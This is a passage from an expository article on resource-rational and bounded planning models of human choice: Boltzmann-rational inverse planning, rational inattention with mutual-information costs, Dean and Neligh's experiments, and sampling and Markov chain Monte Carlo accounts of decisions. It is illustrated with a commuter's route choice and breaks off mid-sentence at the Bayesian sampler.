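# Resource-rational and bounded planning models of human decision makers

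## Background: planning, rewards and limited computation

Resource-rational models describe human thinking as a good use of limited time, attention and computation. They belong to a wider family of bounded planning models, which describe how people choose a course of action when they cannot work out every consequence in advance. Psychologists and economists build such models to explain behaviour, including apparent errors. Because the models describe how a person's wants lead to actions, machine learning researchers can also use them to infer the wants from the actions.

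Older models mostly assumed that people choose what is best for them, either always or with some random errors. An observer who assumes this may conclude that a driver who takes the slower road to work likes that road, when the driver may never have worked out that a faster one exists.

### Choosing a route as a planning problem

Most models in this field start from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. For a commuter driving to work, the *state* is everything about the present that bears on her decision, including the junction she has reached, the time and the traffic she knows about. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as turning onto the motorway. Each action leads to new states with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A *reward* is a number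 representing how much she values a state or outcome. Each minute of driving might count as −1, and a pleasant stretch of river might add a positive reward. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

The *value* of a state is the total reward she can expect from there onwards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey covering both economics and machine learning, give the standard equation for the best achievable value, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

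V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The quantity inside the braces is called Q(s, a), and it is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards.

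Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes on four mornings in five and 45 minutes on the fifth, an average of 25. The back road always takes 27. If the commuter cares only about time, and discounting is negligible over so short a trip, Q is −25 for the motorway and −27 for the back road, so a perfect planner takes the motorway every day.

This is easy with two roads, but the work grows very fast as state variables are added. A problem with d state variables, each divided into N levels, has N to the power d states, so ten variables with ten levels each give ten billion states. According to Rawat and Rust, a single pass of the simplest solution method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. People don't do this much computation for everyday decisions.

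### Working backwards from behaviour

A *planner*, in the sense used throughout, is the process that turns a reward and a situation into a policy. *Inverse planning* means assuming a planner and reasoning back from behaviour to the goals or rewards behind it; machine learning calls it inverse reinforcement learning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision. Computer graphics calculates an image from a scene, and vision has to recover the scene from the image. The tool for the reverse step is Bayes' rule:

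P(reward | behaviour, planner) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each reward was before anyone watched the person act. The term before it is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if the person had that reward. Calculating the likelihood requires a planner, so an observer who assumes a different planner will generally draw a different conclusion from the same behaviour.

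Baker and colleagues used the method to model how people infer each other's goals. Participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes towards possible targets. In the model, a figure can stay put or move in eight directions. Staying put or taking a straight step carries a penalty of 1, and a diagonal step carries a penalty of √2, so an efficient figure takes the shortest open path to its target. Across three experiments, participants judged the figure's goal during the movement, judged it afterwards, and predicted what the figure would do next. The results supported the view that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least in displays this simple.

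In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied the same reasoning to machines that learn from an expert. They argued that a learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions, because behaviour seldom identifies a single one. In their example of a system with four states, at least three quite different reward functions explain the same policy, each assigning the high reward to a different state.

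Route choice has been a common application from early on. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from 2008, developed its method on noisy, imperfect data from real navigation and driving. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps researchers estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and reported a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality.

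### The Boltzmann-rational rule

Perfect planners make poor likelihoods. If a perfect planner would never take the back road, one trip along it gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the commuter cares only about time. Most work therefore assumes a planner that usually picks good actions and sometimes picks worse ones. The standard choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* rule, also called the softmax or logit rule:

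π(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′ and makes the probabilities add to 1. The constant α sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. Ramachandran and Amir describe α as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. With α = 0.5 per minute, the commuter who cares only about time takes the back road on about 27 per cent of mornings. If the back road were ten minutes slower, the figure would drop below 1 per cent.

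The formula has more than one justification. Rawat and Rust explain the economists' version, in which the commuter makes no errors. Each morning she knows things the analyst cannot see, such as a parcel to drop off or a song she wants to finish. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, her choices look Boltzmann-rational to the analyst. Machine learning researchers usually derive the formula by adding a bonus for unpredictability to the reward. Economists have also derived it from a penalty for acquiring information, as described in the next section.

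Suppose the observer considers two hypotheses equally plausible at the start. On the first, the commuter cares only about time. On the second, she also enjoys the back road as much as she would enjoy saving five minutes, and the rule gives her a probability of about 82 per cent of taking it. Seeing her take the back road once raises the probability of the second hypothesis from 50 to about 75 per cent. Seeing her take it five times in a row raises it above 99 per cent, if the trips are treated as independent choices. But if the commuter has never considered the motorway, she takes the back road with certainty on either hypothesis, and no number of trips should change the odds. An observer who still applies the rule becomes almost sure of a preference for which there is no evidence. This mismatch between the planner an observer assumes and the one the person uses is called *misspecification*.

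The Boltzmann-rational rule invites such mismatches because of what it leaves out. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another gives

log( π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) ) = α ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) )

and only the difference in value appears. Imagine a road sign that displays both journey times, 25 and 27 minutes. Then imagine that the 25-minute journey exists only as a sequence of eleven turns through side streets, which a driver could find only by comparing hundreds of combinations. Missing it costs two minutes in either case, so the rule predicts the same 27 per cent of errors. A chess player who loses a queen to a one-move threat and another who loses it to a deep combination are, for the rule, equally likely cases. The chance of an error depends on what the error costs, never on how hard the right answer was to find. An analyst could of course choose a smaller α for the harder problem,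 but the rule gives no guidance on how much smaller.

### From Simon to resource rationality

The idea that a theory of choice should include the difficulty of choosing goes back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in complex choices. He wanted a kind of rationality compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have, and he pointed out that some of the constraints on a decision lie within the person making it.

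His replacement became known as *satisficing*. The person sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. A house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable can decide on each offer as it arrives, without knowing the distribution of future offers. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon tried a related procedure on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best move. There are about 10²⁴ legal continuations over sixteen moves, eight by each player, but he needed to examine fewer than 100. The phrase "bounded rationality" does not occur in the 1955 paper. It first appeared in his 1957 book *Models of Man*, according to the introduction to Competition Policy International's reissue of the article.

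Simon considered subtracting a penalty for search from the payoff, which would have defined an optimal amount of search. He chose not to build on this idea because organisms generally do not know how large the penalty is.

Computer scientists faced the same problem when designing programs. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), observed that a program that eventually finds the right chess move is little use if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. One remedy is to optimise the deliberation as well as the action, which the statistician I. J. Good had called "type II" rationality. Reasoning about which computation to perform next, and when to stop, is called *metareasoning*. It also takes time, and choosing the perfect deliberation is often harder than making the original decision.

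Russell and Subramanian avoided the regress by optimising the agent's program as a whole. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program does at least as well, across the environments it will meet, as any other program its machine can run. Such a program exists by definition, since the comparison covers only programs the machine can run. Finding it may still be very hard, but they proved results for simple cases. For example, if an agent has several decision procedures, each with an expected quality q and a running time t, and each unit of time reduces the value of the result by c, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest q − ct.

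### The definition of resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, carried this standard over to people. For a single decision, the resource-rational procedure is

h_best = argmax over h in H of { E( u(result) | h ) − E( cost | h ) }

The best procedure h in H maximises the expected utility of its result minus its expected *thinking cost*. H is the set of procedures that the person's brain can execute, u(result) is the utility of the judgement or decision that h produces, and E denotes an expected value, given the environment and what the person knows at the start. The thinking cost depends on how long the procedure runs, how much mental capacity it occupies and what that capacity would have been worth elsewhere.

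The commuter might choose a route in one of three ways. Following habit takes no thought and leads to a 30-minute drive on average. Glancing at a traffic app takes one minute and shortens the average drive to 26 minutes. Comparing every route under every forecast takes eight minutes and shortens it to 25. If a minute of thinking counts the same as a minute of driving, the totals are 30, 27 and 33 minutes, so glancing at the app is best, even though the full comparison finds a faster route. If the commuter could use the result of one full comparison every morning for a year, the comparison would add almost no time per trip and would be the best choice.

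Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the optimization, so a person making a decision often only has to follow a simple rule. The person never solves the equation, which answers the objection that this may seem to replace one impossible calculation with another. Because evolution, development and learning have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths relax the definition to require only that a procedure be the best one given what experience and evolution have supplied about the environment. They wrote that it was too early to say how closely people meet even this standard. They offer resource rationality as a method for generating precise models that experiments can then reject.

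Resource rationality is easy to confuse with satisficing and with fast-and-frugal heuristics. Satisficing means stopping at the first option that meets an aspiration level, and its definition doesn't require that level to be a good one. It can be resource-rational, and Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that, where information is costly, satisficing is optimal for certain problems if the aspiration level adapts. Fast-and-frugal heuristics, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others have catalogued, are simple rules that use little of the available information and work because they suit their natural environment. A resource-rational analysis may arrive at the same rule, but it derives the rule from stated operations and costs.

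Models that treat people as optimal planners with added noise, usually through the Boltzmann-rational rule, do not describe how a person reaches a decision. They use the values that a completed calculation would give and add randomness afterwards. A resource-rational model describes the procedure itself, so it can predict which mistakes people will make, because a procedure that stops early or skips some options misses particular answers. It can also predict how long a decision takes.

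### Building a resource-rational model

Lieder and Griffiths set out five steps:

1. Describe the problem that the mental ability solves and what an ideal solution would be. For the commuter, this is reaching work with the highest total reward.
2. Propose the basic operations available to the mind, what each costs, and how much a more accurate answer is worth. Recalling a route might cost little, and imagining a journey junction by junction much more.
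3. Derive the procedure that strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost. Researchers do this by hand or, for complicated strategies, by computer search.
4. Compare the predicted choices and response times with those of real people.
5. Where they disagree, revise the account of the problem or of the mind's operations and costs, then derive the procedure again. Stop once the assumptions are realistic enough.

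The second step contains most of the psychological assumptions. If the listed operations or their costs are wrong, the third step will find the best procedure for a mind unlike a human one. The fifth step gives the modeller a good deal of freedom, which is one source of the objections discussed with the work on cognitive biases. Lieder and Griffiths do allow the process to end in failure, since a researcher who has made reasonable attempts to model the constraints from the available evidence may stop even if people still depart substantially from the model's predictions.

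## Information costs and the logit choice rule

The last example used invented numbers for the commuter's thinking costs. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, replaces them with a general formula. A person starts with beliefs about the situation she may be in, decides what to find out, and then takes the option that looks best. The cost of finding out grows with how closely her choice follows the true situation.

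The theory goes back to *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), which assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a communication channel of finite capacity, a concept from Claude Shannon's information theory. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) instead let a person process as much information as she likes but subtracted λ from her payoff for each unit, so she can process more when more is at stake.

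### Mutual information

The units come from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible situations have probabilities p, their entropy is −Σ p log p. The commuter's motorway is clear on four mornings in five and jammed on the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.50 with natural logarithms. If jams were as common as clear mornings, the entropy would be 0.69, and if she already knew the traffic, it would be 0.

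The *mutual information* between the situation and her choice is the entropy of the situation, minus the average entropy left for someone who has learned which option she picked. An equivalent formula is

I = Σ g(v) Σ P(i | v) log( P(i | v) / P0(i) )

Here v is a situation, written as a list of each option's value to her, and v(i) is the value of option i. She gives the situation probability g(v) in advance, and P(i | v) is the probability that she picks option i when v is the true situation. P0(i) is her overall probability of picking option i, calculated as the average of P(i | v) over all situations, weighted by g(v). A commuter who takes the motorway every day has a mutual information of 0, because her choice never varies with the traffic. One who always takes the faster road has 0.50, the full entropy.

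Matějka and McKay give a reason for making the information cost proportional to mutual information. If a person learns by asking any yes-or-no questions she likes, and each question has the same cost, the expected number of questions she needs is proportional to the mutual information.

### Deriving the rule

The derivation begins by removing the news she receives from the problem. If two different pieces of news lead her to the same choice, she has paid to tell them apart and gained nothing. An optimal strategy therefore attaches a single state of belief to each option she ever picks, and she can be treated as choosing the probabilities P(i | v) directly. She picks them to maximise

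Σ g(v) Σ P(i | v) v(i) − λ I

subject to the probabilities adding to 1 in every situation. The first term is the average value of what she gets, and the second is her thinking cost.

Next, consider moving a little probability from one option to another within a single situation. At the optimum no such move helps, so the value of each option minus its marginal information cost must equal the same number, μ(v), for every option in use:

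v(i) − λ log( P(i | v) / P0(i) ) = μ(v)

Solving for P(i | v), and choosing μ(v) so that the probabilities add to 1, gives the rule:

P(i | v) = P0(i) exp( v(i)/λ ) / Σ P0(j) exp( v(j)/λ )

This still contains P0, which is part of her strategy. Putting the rule back into the objective leaves a simpler problem, which is to choose the P0 that maximise the average over situations of λ log Σ P0(j) exp(v(j)/λ). For every option she ever picks, the solution satisfies

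Σ g(v) exp( v(i)/λ ) / Σ P0(j) exp( v(j)/λ ) = 1

There is no general formula for P0, but small cases are easy to solve. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 45 when jammed, and the back road takes 27. If λ is 5 minutes per unit of information, the commuter takes the motorway on 76 per cent of mornings overall, on 93 per cent of clear mornings and on 8 per cent of jammed ones. Her drive averages 22.1 minutes and her attention adds the equivalent of 1.4 minutes, for a total of 23.5. This is better than ignoring the traffic, which would give a total of 25 minutes, or learning its state perfectly, which would give 23.9.

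If nothing distinguishes the options before she starts looking, P0 is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the Boltzmann-rational rule with α = 1/λ. This derivation gives the rule a foundation other than the hidden influences that Rawat and Rust describe. Matějka and McKay see no clear economic or psychological justification for the distribution those influences are assumed to follow. The derivation also lets us interpret α as the inverse of the price of information, so doubling every value in the problem has the same effect on choices as halving that price.

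The result also holds if cost is any smooth increasing function of mutual information, rather than exactly proportional to it. In that case, λ is the marginal cost at the optimum. With Sims's fixed capacity, λ is instead the value of a little extra capacity. These versions predict different choices when the stakes or the options change. Engh (2026) rederived the main results using optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost, and extended them to arbitrary sets of options.

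A formula of the same shape appears in the free-energy model that Ortega and Braun published in 2013, which borrows its mathematics from thermodynamics. There the person starts from a default policy p0 and pays for departing from it. She maximises

Σ p(i) v(i) − (1/β) Σ p(i) log( p(i) / p0(i) )

and the solution is p(i) proportional to p0(i) exp(β v(i)). The difference lies in where the default comes from. In the free-energy model it is given, and it may suit her circumstances badly, as when someone who has moved house keeps drifting towards the old route. Under rational inattention the default must equal the average of what she actually does. The two agree if she faces many situations and has the default that makes her average penalty smallest, because that smallest average penalty is the mutual information.

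### What P0 does to inferred values

An observer who applies the ordinary Boltzmann-rational rule in effect sets every P0 equal, and the mistake can reverse a preference. Suppose a canteen offers fish and stew. Today the fish is worth 2 to a certain diner and the stew 1, and λ is 1. If P0 is equal, she takes the fish with probability e²/(e² + e), which is 73 per cent. If P0 is 0.2 for fish and 0.8 for stew, the probability falls to

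0.2e² / (0.2e² + 0.8e) = 0.40

The observer sees her choose the fish on about 40 per cent of days like this one. The ordinary rule gives a value difference of log(0.405/0.595), or about −0.39, so he concludes that she prefers today's stew. The true difference is +1, so his error is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. This error does not depend on how much she would enjoy either dish today.

These values of P0 are optimal if the fish is better by 1 on about 36 per cent of days and the stew is better by 1 on the rest. She looks at the food just carefully enough to be 73 per cent sure of whichever dish she takes. Since the stew is usually better, she often takes it on days when a closer look would have shown that the fish was better.

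An observer who knows about P0 can correct for it:

v(i) − v(j) = λ { log( P(i | v) / P(j | v) ) − log( P0(i) / P0(j) ) }

P0 is a frequency, so he can estimate it by counting her choices over a representative run of days. He also has to know which days were good fish days. If he has watched her only on those days, the 40 per cent is equally consistent with a value difference of +1 and her actual P0, or a difference of −0.39 and equal P0, and he cannot tell which is right from more observations of the same kind. Even with the right P0, he can recover value differences only as multiples of λ, a difficulty that also arises in sequential tasks.

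If the fish were the better dish on fewer than 27 per cent of days, the diner would do best not to look at all. She would always take the stew, so P0 for fish would be 0, and her choices would reveal very little about how much she likes good fish. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* develops this part of the model into a theory of optimal consideration sets, the options a person considers.

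Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a given set of prior beliefs, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model, the family that includes the hidden-influence version of the logit rule. An observer who does not know the form of the cost therefore cannot tell from choices made under one set of beliefs whether a person's tastes vary or her attention is limited. The observer has to change the beliefs or the options to find out.

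### Duplicate options and added options

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu criticised the logit rule with an example that became known as the red-bus, blue-bus problem. A traveller who likes the train and the bus equally takes each half the time. The company then adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. Under the logit rule, the traveller now takes each vehicle a third of the time, so the train's share falls from a half to a third. Under rational inattention, the traveller knows in advance that the two buses are worth the same and treats them as one option, so the train keeps its half and the buses split the rest. An observer who applied the logit rule to these shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent would wrongly infer that the traveller values the train 0.69λ more than either bus.

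Matějka and McKay extend this to options that are only partly alike. In their example, the train is always worth ½, and each bus is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0). If the correlation between the buses' speeds is −0.4, both buses are slow on 15 per cent of days, and the train would then be the best choice. But when λ is 0.4, the traveller still never takes the train, because he does better to use his attention to find out which bus is fast.

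Adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which is impossible in any random utility model. For example, a person might choose between a safe option and a risky one that is occasionally slightly better but otherwise worse. Checking which is better isn't worth the effort, so the person always takes the safe one. If a third option is then added that is very good in one of these situations and very bad in the other, checking becomes worthwhile, and the person sometimes finds that the risky option is the best of the three.

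### Experiments with coloured balls

Dean and Neligh (2023) tested the theory in the laboratory in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. A 2017 draft of the paper describes the method in detail. Students saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls. They knew how likely each number of red balls was, and chose between options whose payoffs depended on that number. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and always been right, but very few did. In experiments where attitudes to money might matter, the payoffs were points that raised the chance of winning a cash prize.

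The first experiment tested how adding an option affects choices. The screen held 49 or 51 red balls with equal probability. Option a always paid 50 points. In one version, option b paid 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 55 points if there were 51. Each student faced this choice 75 times, and another 75 times with a third option, c, that paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. Someone who pays 20 points per unit of mutual information should never choose b in the first problem, but should choose it in about 49 per cent of trials once c is available. The data were strong evidence against the principle that adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular, and were broadly consistent with rational inattention. The result counts against random utility models and against signal detection theory, a standard account of perception in which the quality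 of a person's information is fixed.

Dean and Neligh could also test whether *any* information cost would explain the choices, using two conditions from Caplin and Dean (2015) that are together necessary and sufficient for such a cost to exist. The first, *no improving action switches*, requires each option to be the best one given how often each situation held when the person chose it. This checks that people use their information well. The second, *no improving attention cycles*, requires that people could not raise their total expected payoff by reassigning their levels of attention across problems. Suppose someone is right 90 per cent of the time when a correct answer pays 5 points and 70 per cent of the time when it pays 95. Her expected payoffs add up to 71 points. Had she swapped the two levels of attention, she would have earned 89 for the same total effort, so no information cost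 makes her behaviour optimal.

In the second experiment, a correct answer paid 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize, with 50 trials at each level. Here the second condition requires only that accuracy not fall as the reward rises. About 81 per cent of the students showed no significant violation of either condition. Their implied costs varied considerably, so a single λ would describe them poorly.

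Mutual information costs did worse. They require the log-odds of a correct answer to rise in proportion to the reward, so a student who is right 60 per cent of the time for 5 points should be right 96 per cent of the time for 40. The students' accuracy typically rose less than that. An earlier working paper, *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, had reported the same weak response, but its experiments overlap with these, so it isn't an independent replication.

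In this task the Boltzmann-rational rule with a fixed α makes the same prediction, so the result matters to anyone who uses that rule to infer values. If the student answers correctly 80 per cent of the time for a 40-point prize, a learner that had set α from the 5-point problem would infer that the prize is worth only about 17 points to her. It would therefore underestimate how much she values the things she cares about most.

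The third experiment varied the prior beliefs, which determine P0. There were 47 or 53 red balls, a correct answer paid $10, and the probability of the first situation was 50, 60, 75 or 85 per cent. Mutual information costs imply that changing the prior should alter how often people reach each conclusion but not their final confidence. A student who is 80 per cent accurate at even odds should still end up 80 per cent sure of her answer when the odds are 75 to 25, but should choose the favoured option 92 per cent of the time. At 85 to 15 she should stop gathering information. The students mostly used their information well and showed little sign of ignoring the prior. The evidence on final confidence was mixed, which weakens the case for calculating P0 from a person's beliefs rather than from how often she chooses each option.

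### Situations that are hard to tell apart

Mutual information depends only on the probabilities of situations and choices, not on what the situations look like, so telling 50 red balls from 51 has the same information cost as telling 41 from 60. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, traced this to a property they call *invariance under compression*. If two situations give the same payoff for every option, merging them should not change the person's behavior. Caplin and colleagues identify this as the model's key axiom and regard it as describing an ideal form of attention.

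Dean and Neligh's fourth experiment tested the property with between 8 and 20 equally likely numbers of red balls, centred on 50. One option paid $10 for any number in the lower half of the range and the other paid $10 for any number in the upper half. Students made fewer mistakes when the number was far from the boundary, whereas mutual information predicts the same accuracy throughout each half. The 2017 draft also reports a version with no natural sense of distance, in which students looked for the most frequent letter in a grid and judged whether it came before or after N in the alphabet. The prediction held reasonably well in that version. The size of the failure therefore depends on the task, and it should be largest where situations vary gradually, as traffic conditions do.

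The replies keep the framework and change the cost. One family, the *posterior-separable* costs, replaces entropy with another convex function of the person's beliefs. In the version that Dean and Neligh fitted, a second parameter sets how steeply the cost rises as someone approaches certainty. At one setting, the student who is right 60 per cent of the time for 5 points would be right 87 per cent of the time for 40 points, instead of the 96 per cent predicted with entropy. Hébert and Woodford instead address similarity by sorting situations into overlapping neighbourhoods. In their proposal, the cost of telling two situations apart depends on how many neighbourhoods they share.

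In a 2018 draft, Dean and Neligh compared several such costs on the experimental data. The best-fitting costs combined neighbourhoods with either a generalised entropy or a nonlinear function of mutual information. They also mention a market experiment by Ambuehl and others that supported two implications of the original cost other than the two that failed here. The richer costs make it harder for an observer to infer values, since the observer must know or estimate extra parameters and decide which situations count as neighbours.

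None of these information costs covers the effort of planning the commuter's eleven turns through side streets. Even with a complete map and nothing left to learn about the roads, she would still find the quickest route hard to work out. Rational inattention assigns a cost to learning facts but assumes that she draws every conclusion from them effortlessly. Adding a cost for drawing conclusions requires an account of the steps she takes to reach them, such as sampling a few possible outcomes or searching through sequences of actions.

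## Sampling and the variability of choices

One such step is to imagine how a choice might turn out. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel to the airport might picture the traffic on a day like this one, or remember her last trip, and note which route would have been quicker. She may do this a few times and then take the route that was quicker most often. Psychologists call each remembered or imagined outcome a *sample*. If she draws new samples on every trip, her choices will vary even though her beliefs and preferences stay the same, so a model of her behaviour needs no separate error term to explain the variation.

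Sampling offers a simple explanation of *probability matching*. When one of two responses is correct on 70 per cent of trials, the best strategy is to give that response every time, but people often give it on only about 70 per cent of trials. Someone who recalled a single past trial and copied its correct answer would show the same pattern.

### How many samples to draw

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how many samples a person should draw when each one takes time. Suppose each sample independently favours the better route with probability p, and the driver follows the majority of an odd number of samples. If p is 0.7, one sample leads her to the better route 70 per cent of the time. With three samples, at least two must favour it, which has probability

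p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Five samples raise the figure to 83.7 per cent and seven to 87.4. Each extra pair therefore adds less than the one before.

If the better route saves ten minutes on average and each sample takes 0.3 minutes, she can expect to save 6.70 minutes with one sample, 6.94 with three and 6.87 with five, after subtracting the sampling time. She should therefore stop at three. If each sample took half a minute, she should draw only one, and she should guess at random only if each took more than two minutes.

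A real driver does not know p in advance. Vul and colleagues treated all values of p as equally likely and calculated how often the chosen option would be correct on the day. With one sample, the choice is correct 67 per cent of the time. This rises to 70 per cent with three samples and 71 per cent with five, but only to 75 per cent with unlimited sampling.

Vul and colleagues also counted time spent thinking as lost opportunities for other decisions. Someone with 100 seconds who needs one second to act, and earns $1 for each correct answer, can make 100 random guesses and expect $50. If she also spent a second taking a sample before each decision, she would make only 50 decisions and earn at most $50. When a mistake loses as much as a correct answer earns, taking a single sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They thought a ratio near ten was plausible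 for laboratory tasks, but described this as speculation.

The conclusion changed little when people could stop early on easy decisions. With up to 32 options, one sample was still best over a wide range of assumptions about how much time or effort each sample took. When samples took less time or effort, the best number of samples grew with the logarithm of the number of options, which matches the Hick–Hyman law, a long-established finding about response times.

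### Comparison with the logit rule

One form of sampling has the same mathematical shape as the logit rule. If the driver continues until one route leads by T samples, the probability q that she picks the better route satisfies

log( q / (1 − q) ) = T log( p / (1 − p) )

With p at 0.7, she is right 84.5 per cent of the time if she waits for a lead of two, almost the same as if she follows a majority of five. The error rates of the two rules differ most, in relative terms, where errors are rare. At p = 0.99, a lead of two gives about one error in 10,000 choices and a majority of five about one in 100,000, so an experimenter would need a very large number of trials to tell them apart.

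Changing the outcomes makes it easier to distinguish sampling from the Boltzmann-rational rule, because p measures how often an option comes out ahead, not how far ahead it is on average. Suppose jams on the commuter's motorway get worse, so the trip takes 20 minutes on four mornings in five and 65 on the fifth. The motorway now averages 29 minutes and the back road 27. If she imagines one morning before choosing, she will still take the motorway 80 per cent of the time. An observer who applied the logit rule to average times would conclude that she likes the motorway for some reason other than travel time.

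Vul and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Someone who imagines three independent rounds has a 58 per cent chance of never imagining the gun firing. Vul and colleagues suggest that people may compensate by sampling extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this idea into an explanation of the availability bias.

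Raising the stakes provides another test. If the better route saves 20 minutes instead of ten, the driver in the earlier example should draw seven samples instead of three, which raises her accuracy from 78.4 to 87.4 per cent. A logit rule with a fixed α would raise it to 92.9 per cent. The students in Dean and Neligh's experiment also responded less to larger rewards than a fixed α implies, although they inspected a screen rather than imagined outcomes.

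Vul and colleagues looked for the effect of stakes in 25 earlier probability-matching experiments. They used people's choices to estimate how many samples people took, and compared this number with how much people could gain by always giving the more likely response. The correlation was 0.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81. This supports the view that people think more when they have more to gain, but a logit rule with a fixed α also predicts more consistent choices at higher stakes.

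Decision times provide evidence beyond choice frequencies. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) models a person who is unsure how much each option is worth and loses a fixed amount of utility for each unit of time she spends finding out. If her prior beliefs are correct, her quick choices are more likely to be right than her slow ones. Strong early evidence suggests a large difference between the options, while a long wait suggests that they are nearly equal and that further thought is not worth the time. The logit rule makes no prediction about decision times.

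### Individual answers and group averages

Some of the best evidence for sampling comes from patterns across one person's answers. Vul and colleagues describe an analysis by Goodman and others of more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. Averaged together, the participants' answers closely matched a Bayesian model that weighed every possible sorting rule, but each person seemed to apply just one or a few rules across seven test objects. Independent errors on each object would not produce this pattern.

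People's predictions about everyday events show a similar pattern. In a 2006 experiment by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, participants estimated quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to optimal. The spread of answers also resembled the spread of plausible baking times, as if each participant had reported a sample.

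Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that such averages can look optimal even if each individual knows very little. A person who has baked only two cakes may give the same answer as an experienced baker who recalls only two. Vul and colleagues found the same ambiguity when people guessed the prices of products several times. One person's guesses varied less than the guesses of different people, which could mean either that individuals had narrow beliefs or that they reused their samples. Vul and colleagues favour reuse, because other studies found that a person's guesses differ more when more time passes between them and when the person has poorer working memory. They do not extend the argument to perception and movement, where people often come much closer to using all the available information.

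### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The examples so far assume independent samples, but these can be hard to produce. The commuter may easily judge that a clear motorway is four times as likely as a jammed one, but to work out exact probabilities for whole mornings, she would have to add up the plausibility of every combination of weather, roadworks and accidents. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) reviews models in which people avoid this sum by using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of sampling methods from statistics.

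In the simplest version, the commuter starts with one imagined morning and considers a small change to it. If the new morning is more plausible, she adopts it. If it is a quarter as plausible as the old one, she adopts it with probability ¼ and otherwise keeps the old one. She then repeats the process. In the long run she visits each possible morning in proportion to its probability, even though she only compares two at a time.

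The disadvantage is that successive samples resemble each other. Suppose she considers changing the traffic at one step in five. After she imagines a jam, the next sample has an 80 per cent chance of being a jam, compared with 20 per cent for an independent sample. Over a long run, she needs about seven of these samples to learn as much as from one independent sample. Her starting point also matters, because five steps after she imagines a jam, the chance that she is imagining one is still 39 per cent. Some researchers use this effect of the starting point to explain anchoring, the pull of an initial number on later estimates. Vul and colleagues count only independent samples, so a decision based on one of their samples may still involve a lot of thinking.

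In one of several tests that Castillo and colleagues describe, people heard a sound and repeatedly tried to reproduce its duration. Their errors depended on both recent and much earlier errors. Researchers compared three algorithms with these data, and the most successful ran several chains of samples at once and occasionally swapped their positions. In another test, people named heights as if drawing them at random from a bag. Successive heights were closer together than random draws would be, but people almost never repeated one. The best of six sampling algorithms for this task also had momentum, meaning it tended to keep moving in the same direction. The two studies compared different sets of algorithms, so they do not establish that one mental procedure underlies both tasks.

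*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) combines correlated samples with a rule that stops sampling once one answer leads by a certain amount. The same samples produce a person's answer, confidence and response time. For example, someone judging whether a picture contains more than 25 dots takes longer and ends up less confident if her samples hover around 25, because the lead keeps changing. If they cluster around 30, she answers quickly and confidently.

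Such models are hard to use for inverse planning because they have no workable formula for the likelihood of a person's behaviour. Castillo and colleagues instead simulate each model many times and keep the simulations that resemble the data. Their conclusions depend partly on which features of the data they compare.

### The Bayesian sampler

Small samples also distort estimates of probability. Someone who recalls a single throw at a coconut shy, which hit, would estimate her chance of hitting at 100 per cent if she simply reported the frequency. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people moderate such estimates with a prior belief about what probabilities are usually like. If S out of N samples contain the event, the estimate is

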